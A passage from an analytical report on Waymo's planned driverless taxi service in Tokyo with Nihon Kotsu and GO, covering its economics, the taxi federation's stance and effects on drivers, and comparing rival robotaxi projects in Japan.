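On these assumptions, going from 3 cars per supervisor to 20 saves ¥7.3 million per car, while cutting the hardware price by two thirds saves only ¥4 million. With the cheaper hardware, the robotaxi breaks even at only about five cars per supervisor. The savings shrink as each supervisor takes on more cars, and going from 20 to 40 would save only another ¥0.6 million per car.

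Hardware prices should fall. In January, Japan's transport ministry published a chart showing a drop from around ¥100 million per automated vehicle in the early 2020s towards ¥10 million, and eventually much less, as carmakers mass-produce AI-based systems. The ministry labelled the chart an illustration, and the lower end refers to private cars that still need a driver, so it is little help in estimating the price of a bZ4X with Waymo's sensors.

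Income matters at least as much as costs. The taxis in MLIT's sample worked on about 74% of days. A robotaxi that worked on 90% of days and was as busy on each day would bring in about ¥4 million more, minus the cost of extra electricity and wear. But if it made only 16 trips a day instead of 25, it would lose about ¥7 million in income, which would cancel the advantage even in the best column of the table. A car that drives cautiously and takes longer over each trip, or that can't accept trips to half the city, could easily make that few trips.

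The first 100 cars are likely to lose money whatever the hardware costs. The partners have to pay for depots, permits and software development before they have enough cars to spread the expense across, and each supervisor will probably oversee only a few cars at first. Waymo may accept losses in Tokyo to enter the market because it could spread the development costs over many cities, which a taxi company with 50 cars could not do alone.

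### What the taxi trade wants

The taxi federation (全タク連) supports robotaxis as long as taxi companies control them. In an October 2025 resolution, its members promised "active involvement" (主体的な関与) in the technology, which they said should be entrusted with the future of mobility. The federation's conditions are that robotaxis be at least as safe as today's taxis and that its member companies take responsibility for that safety.

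At the same meeting, the federation promised to do everything it could to stop a law allowing full ride-sharing. It argued that the platforms avoid final responsibility for the trips and treat drivers as independent contractors to escape labour law. The two resolutions make more sense as a defence of taxi companies than of drivers' jobs, since a robotaxi needs no driver. Ride-sharing could let Uber carry passengers without a taxi company, while Japan's robotaxi rules keep one in charge.

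The federation's position also suits Nihon Kotsu. Kawanabe, who leads both the federation and the Tokyo association, comes from Nihon Kotsu's founding family and has chaired GO, so he has been close to both of Waymo's Tokyo partners. The federation is therefore not a neutral judge of the project, though its safety condition is no less sensible for that. A small provincial company with no robotaxi partner might see the project differently.

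Nihon Kotsu and GO present the service as coexistence between robotaxis and human-driven taxis, with both in one app. This is a fair description at the planned size. At 2.1 drivers per car, 100 robotaxis would do the work of about 210 people. Tokyo's taxi companies added 2,200 drivers in the latest year, or about 210 every five weeks.

A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis in Tokyo could do the work of more than 10,000 drivers, or about 16% of the present total. Retirements could absorb much of that reduction over 10 years, but little of it over two. Pay might fall before jobs are lost, because drivers earn commission. If robotaxis took many of the easy app bookings in the centre, the remaining drivers would spend more time without passengers and earn less per shift.

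Drivers do not necessarily share their employers' interests. The federation names labour unions among its allies against ride-sharing, where both want to keep out a competitor that uses neither taxi companies nor employees. But when a robotaxi saves a driver's wages, only the company gains. Drivers could reasonably ask for a promise that robotaxis will replace idle cars first, or for the supervisor and depot jobs the service creates. At 20 cars per supervisor, though, there would be only about one supervisor for every ten drivers replaced.

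Some critics think the existing system protects the industry too well. Ōta, a member of the consumer panel, described it as deliberately granting companies monopoly profits in exchange for safety, and asked whether anyone had measured if passengers got enough in return. He also asked why ride-sharing was possible in other countries but not in Japan, a question the chairman ruled outside the subject of the meeting. His criticism also applies to robotaxis, though he did not discuss them. If robotaxis can operate only through taxi companies and at regulated fares, passengers may get more cars at night but not cheaper trips.

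### The rival projects

Uber has the nearest equivalent to Waymo's plan, since both combine a foreign driving system, a Tokyo taxi company and a booking app. In August 2026 Uber's Japanese subsidiary signed an agreement with the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu for a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo (Mishra, 2026, *Uber, Hinomaru Kotsu partner on Tokyo robotaxi pilot*). 财联社's *优步将在东京试点部署Robotaxi 预计2026年底启动* (2026) adds that Hinomaru Kotsu will handle day-to-day management of the fleet, and that the cars will be electric Nissan Leafs using the British company Wayve's driving system.

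| Project | Partners | Vehicle | Driving system | Place | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Nihon Kotsu, GO | Not named | AI with detailed maps, cameras, lidar and radar | Tokyo | Driverless service in 2027 |
| Uber | Wayve, Nissan, Hinomaru Kotsu | Nissan Leaf | End-to-end AI | Tokyo | Pilot by the end of 2026 |
| Nissan | Various | Serena minivan in trials | Mainly programmed rules | Trials in Yokohama | Driverless taxis in fiscal 2027 |
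| TIER IV | Newmo for taxis, carmakers for buses | Several | Open-source software | Buses at 54 sites | No taxi date in MLIT's January overview |
| Monet | Toyota and SoftBank, its owners | Toyota Sienna | May Mobility's system | Toyosu, Tokyo | Small pilot |
| Tesla | None listed for Japan | Its own cars | End-to-end AI with cameras | Texas | None listed for Japan |
| Honda | Cruise (General Motors) | Cruise Origin | Cruise's system | Tokyo | 2026, abandoned |

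Uber's pilot could carry passengers in automated cars before Waymo does, but it would not necessarily be Japan's first robotaxi service. Wayve's London service uses safety drivers, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). If the Tokyo pilot does too, it will be supervised testing with passengers. It is unclear whether the pilot had begun by early December.

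Wayve's end-to-end system does not need a detailed three-dimensional map, so it should be quicker and cheaper to bring to a new city than Waymo's, which requires mapping each area first. Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities in 70 countries. But engineers have more trouble working out why an end-to-end system made a mistake, which could be a serious drawback in front of a public safety commission. Waymo can show the authorities a record of hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres.

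Nissan supplies Leafs for the Uber pilot and has also tested its own taxi service in Yokohama. It plans to offer driverless taxis in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. From the same fiscal year, it intends to sell private cars with Wayve's technology, which will initially require the driver to watch the road. MLIT's overview lists both Nissan's taxi project and Waymo's among systems that depend on programmed rules, but that is a poor description of Waymo's present system, which uses a large AI model.

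TIER IV has wide experience in Japan, but mostly with buses on known routes. A taxi company could in principle use TIER IV's open-source software without depending on one foreign supplier. Monet's service in Toyosu and Nissan's in Yokohama remain small pilots, according to Malay Mail's summary of a Japan Times report.

Tesla could become a strong competitor because it already mass-produces its cars and doesn't use lidar or detailed maps. In January 2026 it began running robotaxis in Austin without a safety monitor on board. A Japanese service would still need a taxi company and the same three approvals as Waymo's. Tesla also has less driving data from Japan than from America because few of its cars are on Japanese roads.

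Honda came closest to doing all this earlier, with a plan to open a driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2026 with Cruise. The plan collapsed when General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business. Honda now works with the American company Helm.ai on private cars, which it hopes to sell from around 2027. Nihon Kotsu and GO depend on Alphabet much as Honda depended on General Motors. But Waymo is in a far stronger position than Cruise was, with about ¥2 trillion raised from investors and a large service in operation. Nihon Kotsu would also still have its ordinary taxis if Waymo left.
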